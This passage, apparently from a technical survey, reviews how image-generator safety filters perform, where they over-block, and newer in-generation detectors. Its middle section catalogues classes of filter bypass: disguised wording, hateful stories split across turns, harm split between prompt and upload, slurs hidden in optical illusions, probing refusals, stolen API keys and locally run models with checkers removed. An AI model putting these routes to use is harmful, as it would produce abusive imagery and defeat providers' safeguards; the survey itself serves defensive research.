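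A filter may detect a category poorly even when that category is on its list. *Going PLACES* (2026) collected images that participants in the Global South had judged harmful and ran them through Google's ShieldGemma 2, which scores violence, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. The filter rated 55.5% of the images safe. Some of the harms fell outside its three categories, but it was worst at detecting the images that participants had labelled sexually explicit.

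In the *UnsafeBench* tests, the average filter did best on sexual and shocking images and worst on hate, harassment and self-harm. Qu and colleagues used the *F1 score*, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Averages were close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking images, but below 0.5 for the three weakest categories. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these numbers are weak evidence about current products, but the reason for the difference probably still holds. Nudity looks fairly similar across images, while a hate symbol may be a small tattoo, and detecting it requires knowledge of what it stands for. Some neo-Nazi and antisemitic symbols got past both GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time, and Q16, the best conventional classifier for hate.

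### Small details and unfamiliar pictures

Most image models accept only a fixed input size, so the filter has to shrink larger pictures. The standard version of the CLIP model in the safety checker takes 224 by 224 pixels. Shrinking a 1,024 by 1,024 picture to that size removes about 95% of its pixels and reduces a line of text 20 pixels high to a little over 4, which is too small to read.

Direct measurements of this effect on output filters are lacking, but Qu and colleagues ran a closely related experiment. They rearranged unsafe images into grids of 2 by 2, 3 by 3 and 4 by 4 smaller pictures, and three classifiers generally made more mistakes as the number of pictures in the grid increased. In a 4 by 4 grid, each picture has only a sixteenth of the area. The experiment used only 17 original images. A grid also looks unlike an ordinary photograph, so lost detail may not be the only cause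 of the extra mistakes.

An operator can check a large picture in sections at full resolution. But covering a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel picture with 224-pixel squares would take 25 passes instead of one, and each pass could produce a false alarm. The operator would still have to check the whole picture, since two harmless sections can form a harmful scene together.

Even without resizing, one embedding has to represent everything in the image. A small forbidden part of a crowded, mostly harmless picture may hardly affect the result. Rando and colleagues suggested dividing images into their components and checking each.

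A filter's accuracy also depends on the style of the image. The safety checker's F1 score for sexual content was 0.833 on real photographs but 0.727 on AI-generated pictures. When Qu and colleagues turned unsafe photographs into oil paintings, the three classifiers, all trained only on real images, generally did worse as the style became stronger. A classifier trained on generated images did better on those than on photographs. Developers can reduce the difference by training on both kinds, but they may have to retrain when a new generator produces different kinds of pictures.

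Changes that people would not notice can also alter a filter's verdict. Faint random noise hardly affected the tested models, which kept at least 94% of their correct verdicts. Noise calculated to mislead a particular classifier was far more effective. Under the strongest method of calculating it, the five conventional classifiers kept 0.3% of their correct verdicts or fewer, while LLaVA, an open multimodal model, kept 71% on real images and 59% on generated ones. After further training on *UnsafeBench* images, LLaVA kept about 90%. Calculating such noise requires access to the classifier's internals, which outsiders do not have when the filter runs on a company's servers.

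### Harm carried by words and layout

A cartoon poster of a smiling child can recommend a dangerous dose of medicine without showing anything violent or sexual. The harm comes from the poster's words and how persuasive it is. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this functional visual harm, meaning harm from what an image helps someone do. The category also includes diagrams of dangerous procedures, forged records, fake app screens and misleading notices in an official style.

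They tested output filters on 500 generated images that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful, and on 200 harmless images of the same types. Their results include five purpose-built moderation models and GPT-5.4 with written instructions:

| Filter | Input | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard v1.2 | Image | 1.6% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Image | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Image | 14.6% | 0% |
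| ImageGuard | Image | 20.4% | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Image and prompt | 43.0% | 0% |
| Shieldstral | Image | 44.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, general policy | Image | 62.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, separate conditions | Image | 90.8% | 0% |

ShieldGemma 2 flagged harmful and harmless images at almost the same rate, so its verdict was practically useless for telling them apart on this test. The model's three categories mostly cover other things, but a service that used it as its only output filter would have practically no protection against forged records or dangerous instructions.

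The last row comes from a method that Zhu and colleagues designed. For each type of harmful function, it checks whether the relevant content is present, whether it could cause substantial harm, and whether the picture supports that harm. It also checks for context that makes the content harmless, such as a warning. The method needs an average of 1.57 model calls per image, compared with one for a single question about whether the image is harmful in general.

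The jump from 62.6% to 90.8% shows that the same model can miss harms simply because the question is too broad. The result probably overstates somewhat how well the method works, since Zhu and colleagues organised the benchmark by the same five types of function that the method uses. Another set of harms might not fit those types as well.

Text in images was also among the harder categories in *PolicyShiftBench*, Song and colleagues' test set, as were regulated goods, brands and private information. The filter has to read small details and then apply exceptions. For example, a picture of an identity card may be acceptable as a sample, but not if it shows a real person's number.

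### Facts that no picture shows

A filter would still make some errors even if it recognised every object and read every word. Suppose two intimate pictures, each showing a different adult, are identical pixel for pixel, but only one of the adults has consented. A filter that receives only the image has to classify both pictures the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them if the policy depends on consent.

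An output filter also cannot always determine whether a person in an image exists. A generator can invent a realistic person or reproduce a private individual whose face the filter has no way of recognising. *False Claims, Credible Images* (2026) tests commercial generators for the related problem of images that look harmless but present false claims as credible evidence.

More context helps with some of these cases. Llama Guard 4 caught nearly three times as many harmful images in the *FVH-Bench* test when it also received the prompt, because a request often reveals what the picture is for. An uploaded photograph of someone also indicates that the result may depict a real person. But it doesn't show whether that person agreed, and a truthful-sounding prompt doesn't prove that they did.

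Services can write rules that depend only on what is visible in a picture. For instance, if a service bans all nude pictures, its filter doesn't have to determine whether the subject consented. The filter can then apply the policy more accurately, but the policy blocks pictures that harm nobody.

### Blocking acceptable images

Wrongly blocked images can be a large part of a filter's errors. On hateful content in *UnsafeBench*, GPT-4V missed 14% of the violating images, compared with 31% for Q16, but it also wrongly flagged 43% of the acceptable ones, compared with 17% for Q16. Qu and colleagues collected these images by searching for hateful material. The acceptable ones were therefore harder to classify than everyday pictures, but a news site or a history teacher might well need them.

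The F1 score can hide such errors. On a test set in which half the images violate the policy, a filter that blocks everything has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, for an F1 score of 0.67. In one half of *PolicyShiftBench*, a small Qwen model had an F1 score of 0.66 and an accuracy of 50%, which means it blocked nearly everything. GPT-5.4 got 67% of the verdicts right on the same images, but its F1 score was 0.58. Choosing between them by F1 score alone would favor the Qwen model, even though it would make the product unusable.

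A reported false-positive rate of zero may also reflect a small sample. Several filters in the *FVH-Bench* test blocked none of 200 harmless images, but their true rate for similar images could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At OpenAI's volume, that would be about 60 million wrongly blocked images a week. To support a claim about a service that large, a test needs many thousands of acceptable images, chosen to resemble what its users request.

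Over-blocking also affects some subjects more than others. When Rando and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the safety checker blocked 8 of 15 attempts, though none of the pictures was explicit. It blocked none when they replaced his name with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP happened to place pictures of Trump close to one of the forbidden concepts.

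*Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Riccio, Curto and Oliver, 2024) audited five image models with prompts about people, on topics that can attract social stigma. The models did not behave as the companies' published guidelines described, and sometimes censored too much. The audit tested whole models, so an output filter may not have caused every refusal.

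*Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (Hao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) treats safety, fairness and the equity of the measurements themselves as separate matters. An overall error rate can hide a large difference between groups. If pictures of one group make up 5% of acceptable images, and the filter wrongly blocks 10% of them but only about 0.5% of the rest, its overall false-positive rate is about 1%. The operator will notice the difference only by measuring each group separately.

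## The known classes of filter bypass

A filter bypass is any method of getting a forbidden picture past the checks. Filters make mistakes in ordinary use, but an attacker looks for them. Some bypasses rely on timing, such as when a service releases a copy of the picture before the check finishes. Most of the others break one of six assumptions about how people ask for harmful pictures and how the filter stack handles them.

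### Recognisable words

The simplest prompt filter checks a request against a list of forbidden words. An attacker can bypass it by describing the same picture in words that are not on the list.

Trained classifiers judge the whole request, but they have a similar weakness. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that these classifiers learn from a fixed set of examples and generalise poorly to harmful content outside it. None of the five safety filters tested in the paper could recognise the full range of risks in its 14 categories. Prompt classifiers also have to be fast, because they run before each image is generated. According to *InGuard* (2026), which presents a defence developed at Alibaba, this pushes providers towards small language models, whose limited capacity makes them less accurate.

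*Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu et al., 2026) reports a possible sign of word-matching in a commercial system. OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini refused every edit with one harmful instruction but allowed 33% of edits with another, although a moderation tool gave both instructions the same score. Yang and colleagues suspect that particular words triggered the refusals. However, the first instruction was to add unsafe elements, and the second was to make unsafe content more prominent. Half of the test pictures contained nothing unsafe to emphasise, so the difference in refusal rates may have been justified.

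The output filter can still catch a disguised request, because new wording does not change what the finished picture shows. A provider can also improve the prompt filter by running it on the embeddings that the generator computes from the prompt to steer the picture. InGuard's classifier works this way, so it benefits from the generator's large text encoder without running a second language model.

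The classifier grades prompts as benign, borderline or unsafe. The system leaves benign prompts alone and blocks unsafe ones. For borderline prompts, it shifts the embeddings towards safe content and tries to return an acceptable picture. A later check, during generation, looks for any remaining harmful content. An honest user with a borderline request gets a picture instead of a refusal, though it may differ from what they asked for.

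A classifier that reads embeddings still learns from examples, so the basic problem remains. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) lists several defences of this kind and notes that adversarial prompts can produce unsafe pictures despite existing safeguards. In tests reported in *SafeGuider* (2025), attacks succeeded 25% to 38% of the time even against the more robust open-source prompt filters.

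### Judging each turn alone

An attacker can spread a harmful result over several requests in a conversation, each of which looks acceptable by itself. If all the requests edit one picture, the last version contains the forbidden content, and the output filter may catch it. If the requests produce a series of pictures, each one may follow the rules even though the series is harmful.

*Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two drawings from a 1936 Nazi children's book. In the first, a prosperous couple consults a thin Jewish lawyer. In the second, the couple is poor and the lawyer is fat and rich. Each drawing shows a fairly ordinary scene, and the antisemitic message comes from their order.

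To test current systems, researchers wrote 55 hateful stories of two to five pictures each, in two languages and three visual styles, and ran every version three times on five models from Google and OpenAI. The models completed 4,717 of 4,950 attempts, or 95%, and some of the failures may have been technical rather than refusals. Human annotators judged between 80% and 99% of each model's completed stories to be hateful. The two models with the lowest figures scored lower because they often garbled the Chinese lettering that carried the message, not because they were safer. Their figures for English stories were 97% and 99%.

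Showing a filter the whole series at once helps only if the filter can interpret the images together as a story. OpenAI's Moderation API, which does not cover hate in images, flagged 7.3% of the hateful series. The best general-purpose model flagged 67.5%.

Leng and colleagues got better results by checking earlier. Before each new picture, their monitor reads all the user's prompts so far and stops the session if a hateful story is emerging. It caught 97.3% of the hateful stories and wrongly stopped 2 of the 110 harmless ones (1.82%). When the user supplied the first picture, the monitor examined that too, and it caught 92.6% of the hateful stories with no false alarms on 990 harmless series.

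The harmless stories closely resembled the hateful ones, so false alarms might be rarer in ordinary use. But all the test material came from 55 pairs of short stories, and real conversations are longer and more varied.

Research on chat models also supports checking whole conversations. *SafeMT* (2025) tested 17 multimodal chat models and found that attacks succeeded more often as harmful dialogues got longer. *THRD* (2026) presents a defence for text models that checks whether the topics become more sensitive and whether earlier turns are steps towards a harmful goal. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a text model to assess the user's intent and commit to a safety decision before it replies, which makes the model modestly less helpful.

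A session monitor needs the session history. It cannot connect requests from separate sessions or accounts unless the provider stores and links them, which means keeping more data about every user. A website that receives only the finished pictures must judge them without the prompts. In that situation, the best method Leng and colleagues tried had a model describe the story before judging it, and it caught 80.2%.

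### Judging text and uploads separately

An attacker can also pair an uploaded picture with an instruction so that each passes its own check but the two together produce something harmful. The altered holiday snapshot described earlier is an example.

Yang and colleagues measured how much commercial editing systems consider the picture as well as the instruction. They took 330 safe and 330 unsafe images and combined each with nine instructions, three of them neutral, three meant to reduce harm and three harmful. The table gives the share of edits that the Google and OpenAI systems refused:

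| Instruction | Google, safe image | Google, unsafe image | OpenAI, safe image | OpenAI, unsafe image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, such as adjusting brightness | 10.6% | 24.2% | 6.8% | 22.4% |
| Harm-reducing, such as blurring private details | 11.2% | 20.2% | 7.2% | 20.5% |
| Harmful | 86.9% | 87.3% | 81.5% | 81.7% |

The instruction affected refusals far more than the picture did. When the instruction was harmful, the picture changed the refusal rate by less than half a percentage point. The systems also refused requests to improve an unsafe picture about as often as requests to obscure the unsafe part of it. The rates differed by only 4 percentage points for Google and 2 for OpenAI, although a system that judged text and image together should refuse requests to obscure unsafe content much less often.

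These results partly reflect weak image checks. The pictures were unsafe on their own, so a good upload filter could have stopped them without checking the instruction. For sexual content, where such filters are more mature, OpenAI's system allowed only 14.8% of edits to unsafe pictures, compared with 68.1% for hateful content. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that refusing a neutral edit is debatable, because brightening a violent photograph may not create new harm. They tested gemini-2.5-flash-image and gpt-image-1-mini, which are older than the companies' current models, and recorded only whether the systems returned a picture.

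For Images 2.5, OpenAI describes analyzing uploads and prompts together, which addresses this problem directly. OpenAI publishes results only for the whole filter stack, so this check's contribution is unclear. The output filter provides another opportunity to catch a violation, since the edited picture contains whatever the text and upload produced together. It works best if it also receives the original, because a filter that receives only the result cannot detect that someone's clothes have changed.

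### Pictures that filters and people see differently

Output filters can miss things that are obvious to a person, and an attacker can exploit this by hiding a message in an ordinary-looking scene. In *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied optical illusions in which the arrangement of a landscape or a crowd forms a slur or a hate symbol. They generated 1,860 pictures. Annotators found the hidden message in 1,571 of them, and noticed it immediately in about two thirds of those.

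The best of six moderation classifiers flagged 20.9% of the pictures with hidden hate speech and 24.5% of those with hidden symbols. Some of the six do not cover hateful images, so hiding the message was not the only reason for the poor results. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, allows a fairer comparison because it recognised every message when shown plainly, but only about 3% when hidden. None of the nine general-purpose models recognised more than 10.2% of the hidden messages, and they also failed to read hidden digits, which are not hateful. Newer models may do better.

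Qu and colleagues trace the failure to image encoders such as CLIP, which gave similar embeddings to pictures of the same scene whatever message they contained. The captions in CLIP's training data usually describe only the most obvious content. A person can ignore the details and look for a larger pattern, but CLIP produces one fixed embedding for each picture.

A service can detect more of these illusions by altering the picture before checking it. When Qu and colleagues blurred the fine detail and increased the contrast, GPT-4o's detection rate rose from 3% to 70%, and the Q16 classifier's rose from 21% to 82%. Blurring also destroys small print and symbols, so the service would have to check the original as well, which would take more computing and produce more false alarms. A classifier trained on such illusions was 93.8% accurate, but its training and test pictures came from the same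 collection, so it may do worse on other kinds of illusion.

Checking inputs can help too. A message uploaded to a hosted service may still be plainly visible when it arrives, which makes a filter much more likely to recognise it.

Offensive words printed openly in a generated image can also get past filters. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) found that existing filters for written text and for visual scenes were ineffective against them.

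### What a refusal gives away

An attacker can submit variations of a refused request and use the responses to learn where the filter's limits are. The same information helps honest users, who would otherwise have to guess what was wrong. In OpenAI's sample code, a request for a poster humiliating a coworker fails, and the program can use the category "harassment" to suggest removing the abusive language.

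The category and stage that OpenAI's error messages can include, and the scores they leave out, would not benefit attackers and honest users equally:

- **The category** tells an honest user what to change. It tells most attackers little, because they usually know which rule they are trying to break.
- **The stage** shows whether the problem was in the request or in the generated picture. For an attacker, a block at the output stage also means that the request got past the prompt filter. Hiding the stage would not protect this information completely, since a refusal that arrives late suggests the same thing.
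- **A score** would help a developer understand borderline cases. It would also show an attacker whether a failed attempt had come closer to the threshold, whereas without scores all blocked attempts in a category look alike.

Reporting the category but not the scores is therefore a reasonable compromise, though OpenAI gives no figures on how much its messages help either group. OpenAI also advises developers to show users a generic message and keep the details for logs and support. This limits what an attacker can learn through another company's app, but an attacker with a developer account receives the details directly.

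Repeated attempts can succeed even if refusals contain no explanation. Suppose a filter stack misses 1% of forbidden requests of a given kind, and its errors are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for 10 attempts and 63% for 100. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so simple repetition would succeed less often than this, but an attacker who learns from each response could do better.

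The provider can respond by monitoring patterns across requests. For biological misuse, OpenAI adds the image monitor's findings to the signals that can lead to a suspension. In the invented example, suspending an account after 10 blocked attempts would keep the attacker's chance of success at about 10% per account. OpenAI may also require organisations to verify themselves before using its image models through the API, which makes a suspended account harder to replace. But a medical illustrator or a war historian might also run into many refusals, so an automatic limit would sometimes suspend legitimate users.

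Some services could avoid refusing requests. InGuard alters the request, and *SafeEditor* (2025) proposes editing the finished picture until it is safe. This gives an attacker a less clear signal than a refusal, but an honest user may not realise that a filter has changed the result.

### Routes around the filter

A person can avoid a service's controls by using someone else's access or by running a model on their own computer. The two cases need different defences.

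An attacker using a stolen account or API key still sends requests to the provider's servers, so every check that runs there can still work. But the account may have looser settings or permissions that the attacker could not have obtained, and until somebody notices the theft, the requests appear to come from a legitimate customer. This problem was central to a case that Microsoft took to court. Providers can revoke stolen keys, look for sudden changes in how a customer uses the service, and prevent customers from switching off the most important checks. Suspending the account also punishes the victim, and the attacker can move on to another key.

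When someone runs a downloaded model locally, the developer no longer controls the checks, and the user can leave out the output filter. For *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu and colleagues switched off Stable Diffusion's safety checker to keep it from interrupting their experiment. When they switched it back on, it blocked only 3.0% of the pictures.

Yang and colleagues compared two versions of an image editor from Alibaba's Qwen family that share an underlying model. The online version blocked 6.8% of 5,940 requests, including 61.9% of edits to unsafe sexual images, while the local version blocked none. This suggests that the online version's protection came from the service around the model, though its blocks appeared only as unexplained errors.

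InGuard doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. This makes it easy to add to a hosted service, but also just as easy for a user running the model locally to remove. A downloaded model keeps only the protections in its training data and weights.

Developers can remove harmful material before training, as OpenAI tries to do with explicit images for its hosted models. They can also retrain a finished model to suppress a subject, which researchers call *concept erasure*. *TEA* (2026) reports that erasure through training is persistent but often takes a lot of computation and risks making unrelated pictures worse. Methods that need no training take less computation but remain vulnerable to adversarial prompts. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) adds that erasure is often incomplete and may fail when the user paraphrases the request. A model does not store each subject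 separately, so removing one can damage others.

Zhang and colleagues tested nine defences that change the model or guide its generation. The defences were poor at suppressing several kinds of harmful content at once, and some retraining left the model unusable. Protection can be narrow even before anyone adds a defence. The openly available model PixArt produced risky pictures for 20.8% of sexually explicit prompts but 91.2% of bloody ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers concentrate on pornography and neglect other risks.

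Someone who has the weights can also train the model further. *SafeVision* (2025) notes that many open-source image models have been adapted specifically to produce sexual content, so a user may not need to defeat the original model's protections. A social network or web host can still run its own filter on uploaded pictures, but this doesn't cover pictures that users keep private.

An attacker can combine several of these methods, so a real incident may fit more than one row of this table:

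| Class | Broken assumption | Layer affected | Remaining defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised request | Harmful requests use recognisable words | Prompt filter | Classifier on the generator's embeddings; output filter |
| Harm spread over turns | Checking each turn alone is enough | Prompt and output filters | Monitor that reads the whole session |
| Harm split between text and upload | Checking text and images separately is enough | Prompt filter | Combined check of both; output filter |
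| Hidden content | The output filter reads a picture as a person does | Output filter | Extra check on an altered copy; input checks |
| Repeated probing | Refusals teach the attacker nothing | Prompt and output filters | No scores in error messages; monitoring across requests; suspensions |
| Stolen access | Every request takes the filtered route under its owner's control | Account controls and customer settings | Mandatory server checks; revoking keys |
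| Locally run model | Every request takes the filtered route | All external filters | Training data and weights; filters on sites where users post pictures |

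## Checking the image while it is being generated

A diffusion model builds a picture over many steps, and an output filter can check it only once it is finished. *In-generation detection* instead checks the picture using the generator's intermediate states. If it flags the picture as forbidden before the first preview is due, the service can withhold every preview and avoid the exposure window that unchecked previews create. The service can also stop generating and save the remaining computation.

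An early check also has information that a prompt filter lacks. Generation starts from random noise, so the same prompt can produce an acceptable picture on one attempt and a forbidden one on the next. Liu, Zhang and Long (2025), in *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, measured this with ten pictures per prompt, using prompts from I2P, a public collection of 4,703 prompts for inappropriate pictures. About 83% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe picture, but only 32% of the pictures were unsafe. A prompt filter either allows or blocks all ten attempts, so it will often be wrong about some.

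### Why early states are hard to read

In training, developers add noise to the latent of a real picture according to this formula:

zₜ = √ᾱₜ · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here z₀ is the clean latent, ε is random noise, and zₜ is the mixture after t rounds of added noise. The number ᾱₜ starts near 1 and falls towards 0 as t increases, so the clean latent's share of the mixture shrinks. Generation runs in reverse, so its first steps work on states that are almost entirely noise.

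The table follows one number in the latent, with an invented clean value of 1 and a noise value of −1.5:

| Stage of generation | ᾱₜ | Weight of the picture | Weight of the noise | Resulting value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.98 | −1.27 |
| Middle | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | −0.35 |
| Late | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.68 |

In the first two rows, the value has the wrong sign. A detector can still get some information from an early state, because the noise differs randomly from cell to cell while a picture has large areas where the values are similar. If 64 neighbouring cells all have a clean value of 1, averaging them reduces the typical noise from 0.98 to about 0.12, which is less than the picture's contribution of 0.20. Large shapes therefore become detectable before small details.

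The generator's own estimate of the noise, ε̂, offers another way in. Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the clean latent:

ẑ₀ = (zₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √ᾱₜ

Suppose the network estimates the noise in the early row as −1.45 instead of −1.5. The formula then gives a clean value of about 0.76 instead of 1. Dividing by a small √ᾱₜ magnifies an error of 0.05 in the noise estimate to an error of almost 0.25 in the picture.

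Even so, the early steps determine much of what the picture will show. Liu and colleagues used a prompt about a girl covered in blood for the first step of one generation, then a prompt about a dog on grass for the rest. The finished picture still contained blood. This is a single example, but it explains why a state that looks like static might contain information useful to a detector.

### IGD: classifying the predicted noise

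IGD, one of the first detectors of this kind, uses the noise estimate directly. In *Seeing It Before It Happens*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) pass the estimate that Stable Diffusion 1.5 makes at step 5 of 50 to a small five-layer neural network. If the network classifies the request as unsafe, generation stops. The check adds very little computation because the generator has to compute the estimate anyway.

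Yang and colleagues trained the classifier on 1,400 prompts from I2P and 1,400 harmless captions from COCO, a collection of ordinary photographs. It was 91% accurate on new prompts from the same sources. It was 94% accurate on sexual prompts that attack programs had rewritten to get past filters, although its training included no such attacks. Their explanation is that plain and disguised prompts lead to similar noise estimates because both have to make the generator draw the same kind of picture.

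IGD's false-positive rates are less encouraging. When the threshold was set to catch 95% of the unsafe prompts, IGD also flagged 26% of the harmless captions in the ordinary test and 7% in the attack test.

The training data also leaves some doubt about what the classifier learned. Yang and colleagues labelled every I2P prompt as unsafe, though Liu and colleagues found that most pictures generated from these prompts were acceptable. Many I2P prompts ask for elaborate digital art, whereas COCO captions describe everyday scenes. A classifier could therefore do well partly by distinguishing art prompts from photo captions.

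Accuracy also varied by step, falling from 91% at step 5 to 81% at step 15, then recovering to 90% at step 50. This is unexpected, because a detector that relied only on the emerging picture should improve steadily as the noise clears. Yang and colleagues don't explain the dip. Combining the estimates from all the tested steps raised accuracy to 97%, but that required finishing the picture.

### Wukong: reading the network's features

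Wukong, the detector that Liu and colleagues developed, looks inside the generator's network instead of at its output. It relies on *cross-attention* layers, which connect the words of a prompt to regions of the picture:

1. The generator runs normally until step 10, and Wukong takes the features that are about to enter the last cross-attention layer.
2. Wukong replaces the user's prompt with seven words for forbidden content, such as "violence" and "sexual". It uses the generator's own weights to score how well each region matches each word.
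3. For each word, it combines the features of all regions, giving more weight to those that match.
4. A small trained network turns the result into a probability for each category. If the highest exceeds 0.5, generation stops.

In symbols, the second and third steps are F = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. Q represents the seven words, K and V represent the regions, and d is the length of the lists being compared. Softmax turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1.

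Liu and colleagues trained Wukong on labelled pictures, not just labelled prompts. They generated 76,400 pictures from 7,640 prompts and labelled the pictures with GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, using OpenAI's moderation tool as a second opinion. People checked about 10% of the labels. On pictures from new prompts in this collection, Wukong was 95% accurate, compared with 76% for OpenAI's moderation tool given only the prompt. On I2P, the figures were 86% and 75%. Because AI models supplied the labels, these figures partly measure agreement with those models.

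Information about the category helped Wukong detect unsafe images. When Liu and colleagues trained a version with only "safe" and "unsafe" labels, the *AUC* was 0.89 instead of 0.95. The AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen unsafe item a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Wukong's AUC already exceeded 0.7 on all three test collections at the first generation step, and it peaked within the first ten steps.

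Wukong's classifier takes about as long as one denoising step, so it adds little time to generating an image in 50 steps. Its dependence on the U-Net, the type of network in the early Stable Diffusion models, is a larger practical problem. Many newer generators use a Transformer instead, so an operator would have to adapt Wukong for them.

### FlowGuard: decoding a rough picture

A service with several generators would ideally use one detector for all of them, but each generator has its own latent format, so a classifier trained on one generator's latents cannot process another's. *FLOWGUARD* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by first converting every latent into an ordinary image.

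The normal decoder is a large neural network. FlowGuard replaces it with a linear formula:

x̂ = Wz + b

Each colour value in the picture x̂ is a weighted sum of numbers in the latent z, plus a constant. The smallest version has 12 weights, one for each combination of four latent channels and three colours. It produces a blurry picture of 128 by 128 pixels with slightly wrong colours, but a person can still recognise the scene. As few as 100 pairs of latents and pictures were enough to fit a usable decoder.

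FlowGuard then applies a *low-pass filter*, which removes rapid changes between neighbouring pixels and keeps gradual ones. This suppresses noise for the same reason that averaging does in the 64-cell example, but it also suppresses fine detail.

An image classifier then checks what is left. It is trained first on nearly finished pictures and then on progressively noisier ones, down to step 20 of 50. Yang and colleagues found that this order mattered. A version trained at a single noise level reached an F1 score of 0.78 around steps 20 to 25 but fell to 0.67 by step 49, when the picture was almost clean. The version trained in stages rose from 0.75 at the earliest tested steps to 0.95 at the end.

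Yang and colleagues tested FlowGuard at step 20 with nine generators. It had trained on pictures from five of them, and for the other four they fitted only a new linear decoder:

| Generator | In training? | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt | Yes | 87% | 94% |
| Flux 1 | Yes | 91% | 92% |
| Flux 2 | Yes | 87% | 90% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Yes | 86% | 89% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Yes | 90% | 88% |
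| Qwen-Image | No | 83% | 87% |
| Z-Image | No | 89% | 85% |
| SDXL | No | 74% | 66% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | No | 80% | 65% |

A single detector can therefore work with new generators, but not reliably. With SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, it missed about a third of the unsafe pictures. An operator would have to test it on every new generator rather than rely on earlier results.

Filters designed for finished pictures performed much worse on the same noisy images. Falconsai, a conventional classifier, was 45% to 58% accurate and apparently put every picture in the same category. LlavaGuard, a model built for moderation, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a general multimodal model, were 35% to 62% accurate. This is little better than chance, since the test set had roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe pictures. A service therefore cannot expect its ordinary output filter to work as well on previews as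 it does on finished pictures.

These results don't show that FlowGuard is a better filter overall, because Yang and colleagues didn't retrain the other three on noisy pictures. Some of the published figures for those three also cannot be right. For Stable Diffusion 3, the table gives Qwen3-VL-8B a recall of 100% and a precision of 2%, which would require almost 10,000 false alarms, but the test used only 200 safe and 200 unsafe pictures. The claim that FlowGuard improves the F1 score by more than 30% is based on this comparison.

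Yang and colleagues report that the linear formula cut the time to turn latents into pictures from 8.1 seconds to 0.2, and peak memory by over 97%. But 8.1 seconds is unusually slow. In tests of CSTI, a later detector, Stable Diffusion 1.5 took 2.4 seconds to generate an entire picture, including decoding. The linear formula certainly uses less computation, but many operators would save far less than eight seconds.

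### InGuard: estimating the finished latent

FlowGuard decodes the current noisy state. Alibaba's InGuard, which also classifies and adjusts prompts to defend against disguised requests, runs a detector on an estimate of the finished latent.

The newer generators it covers use *flow matching*, which treats generation as movement along a path from noise to picture. In training, the path is a straight line:

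xₜ = t · x₁ + (1 − t) · x₀

Here x₀ is noise, x₁ is the clean latent, and t runs from 0 to 1. In this notation, t increases during generation. The network predicts the velocity v, meaning the direction and speed of the movement. Following that velocity for the remaining time gives an estimate of the finished latent:

x̂₁ = xₜ + (1 − t) · v

For example, if the noise value is −1.5 and the clean value is 1, the state at t = 0.3 is −0.75. The correct velocity is 2.5, and −0.75 + 0.7 × 2.5 gives the clean value of 1. If the network predicts 2.3 instead, the estimate is 0.86. The generator needs the velocity for its next step anyway, so the estimate adds only simple arithmetic. Running the classifier on it takes additional computation.

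Labelled latents are slow to produce because the generator has to make a picture for each one, which took between 5 and 28 seconds in Alibaba's setup. The researchers therefore first trained the detector on ordinary photographs converted into latents. Converting each one took 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. The detector learned to extract from each latent the same features that an existing image classifier extracts from the photograph. This step raised the detector's average F1 score on one generator by 3.6 percentage points when the final training used only 5,000 labelled examples, and by 0.8 points when it used 50,000.

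*InGuard* reports the most useful comparison with a finished-image filter, because both classifiers use the same network design. Across five generators, checking about halfway through generation lowered the average F1 score by only 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points. An early check may lose little accuracy, at least for the three categories tested: pornography, gore and five cartoon characters. In all three, the picture's main subject is visible early. The results don't cover harms that depend on details that appear later, such as small print on a forged document.

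Stopping at the chosen step avoids 50% to 56% of the denoising steps. The share of time saved could be smaller, because this figure excludes the time spent processing the prompt, running the classifier and decoding the picture. Many recent generators also need fewer steps, so there are fewer to skip. One of the five generators finishes in nine steps, so stopping after InGuard's check at the fourth skips only five.

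The complete InGuard system was about as safe as a conventional pair of prompt and output filters. With InGuard, 97.9% to 98.8% of requests ended without an unsafe picture, compared with 97.0% to 98.8% for the conventional pair. InGuard interfered with 2.6% to 4.5% of harmless requests, by blocking them or noticeably changing the picture, compared with 9.3% to 10.6% for the conventional filters. The two systems used different thresholds and rules for handling borderline prompts, so the difference cannot be attributed to the latent detector alone.

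### CSTI: comparing prompted and unprompted activations

*When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (October 2026) presents a simpler detector, Conditional Semantic Trajectory Interception (CSTI). It uses *classifier-free guidance*, a common technique in which the generator runs its network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without. The generator then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions, which makes the picture follow the prompt more closely.

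CSTI looks at this difference inside the network, before the final prediction:

1. At steps 5, 10 and 15, it takes the activations, or internal values, of one layer from both runs and subtracts them: D = H(prompt) − H(no prompt).
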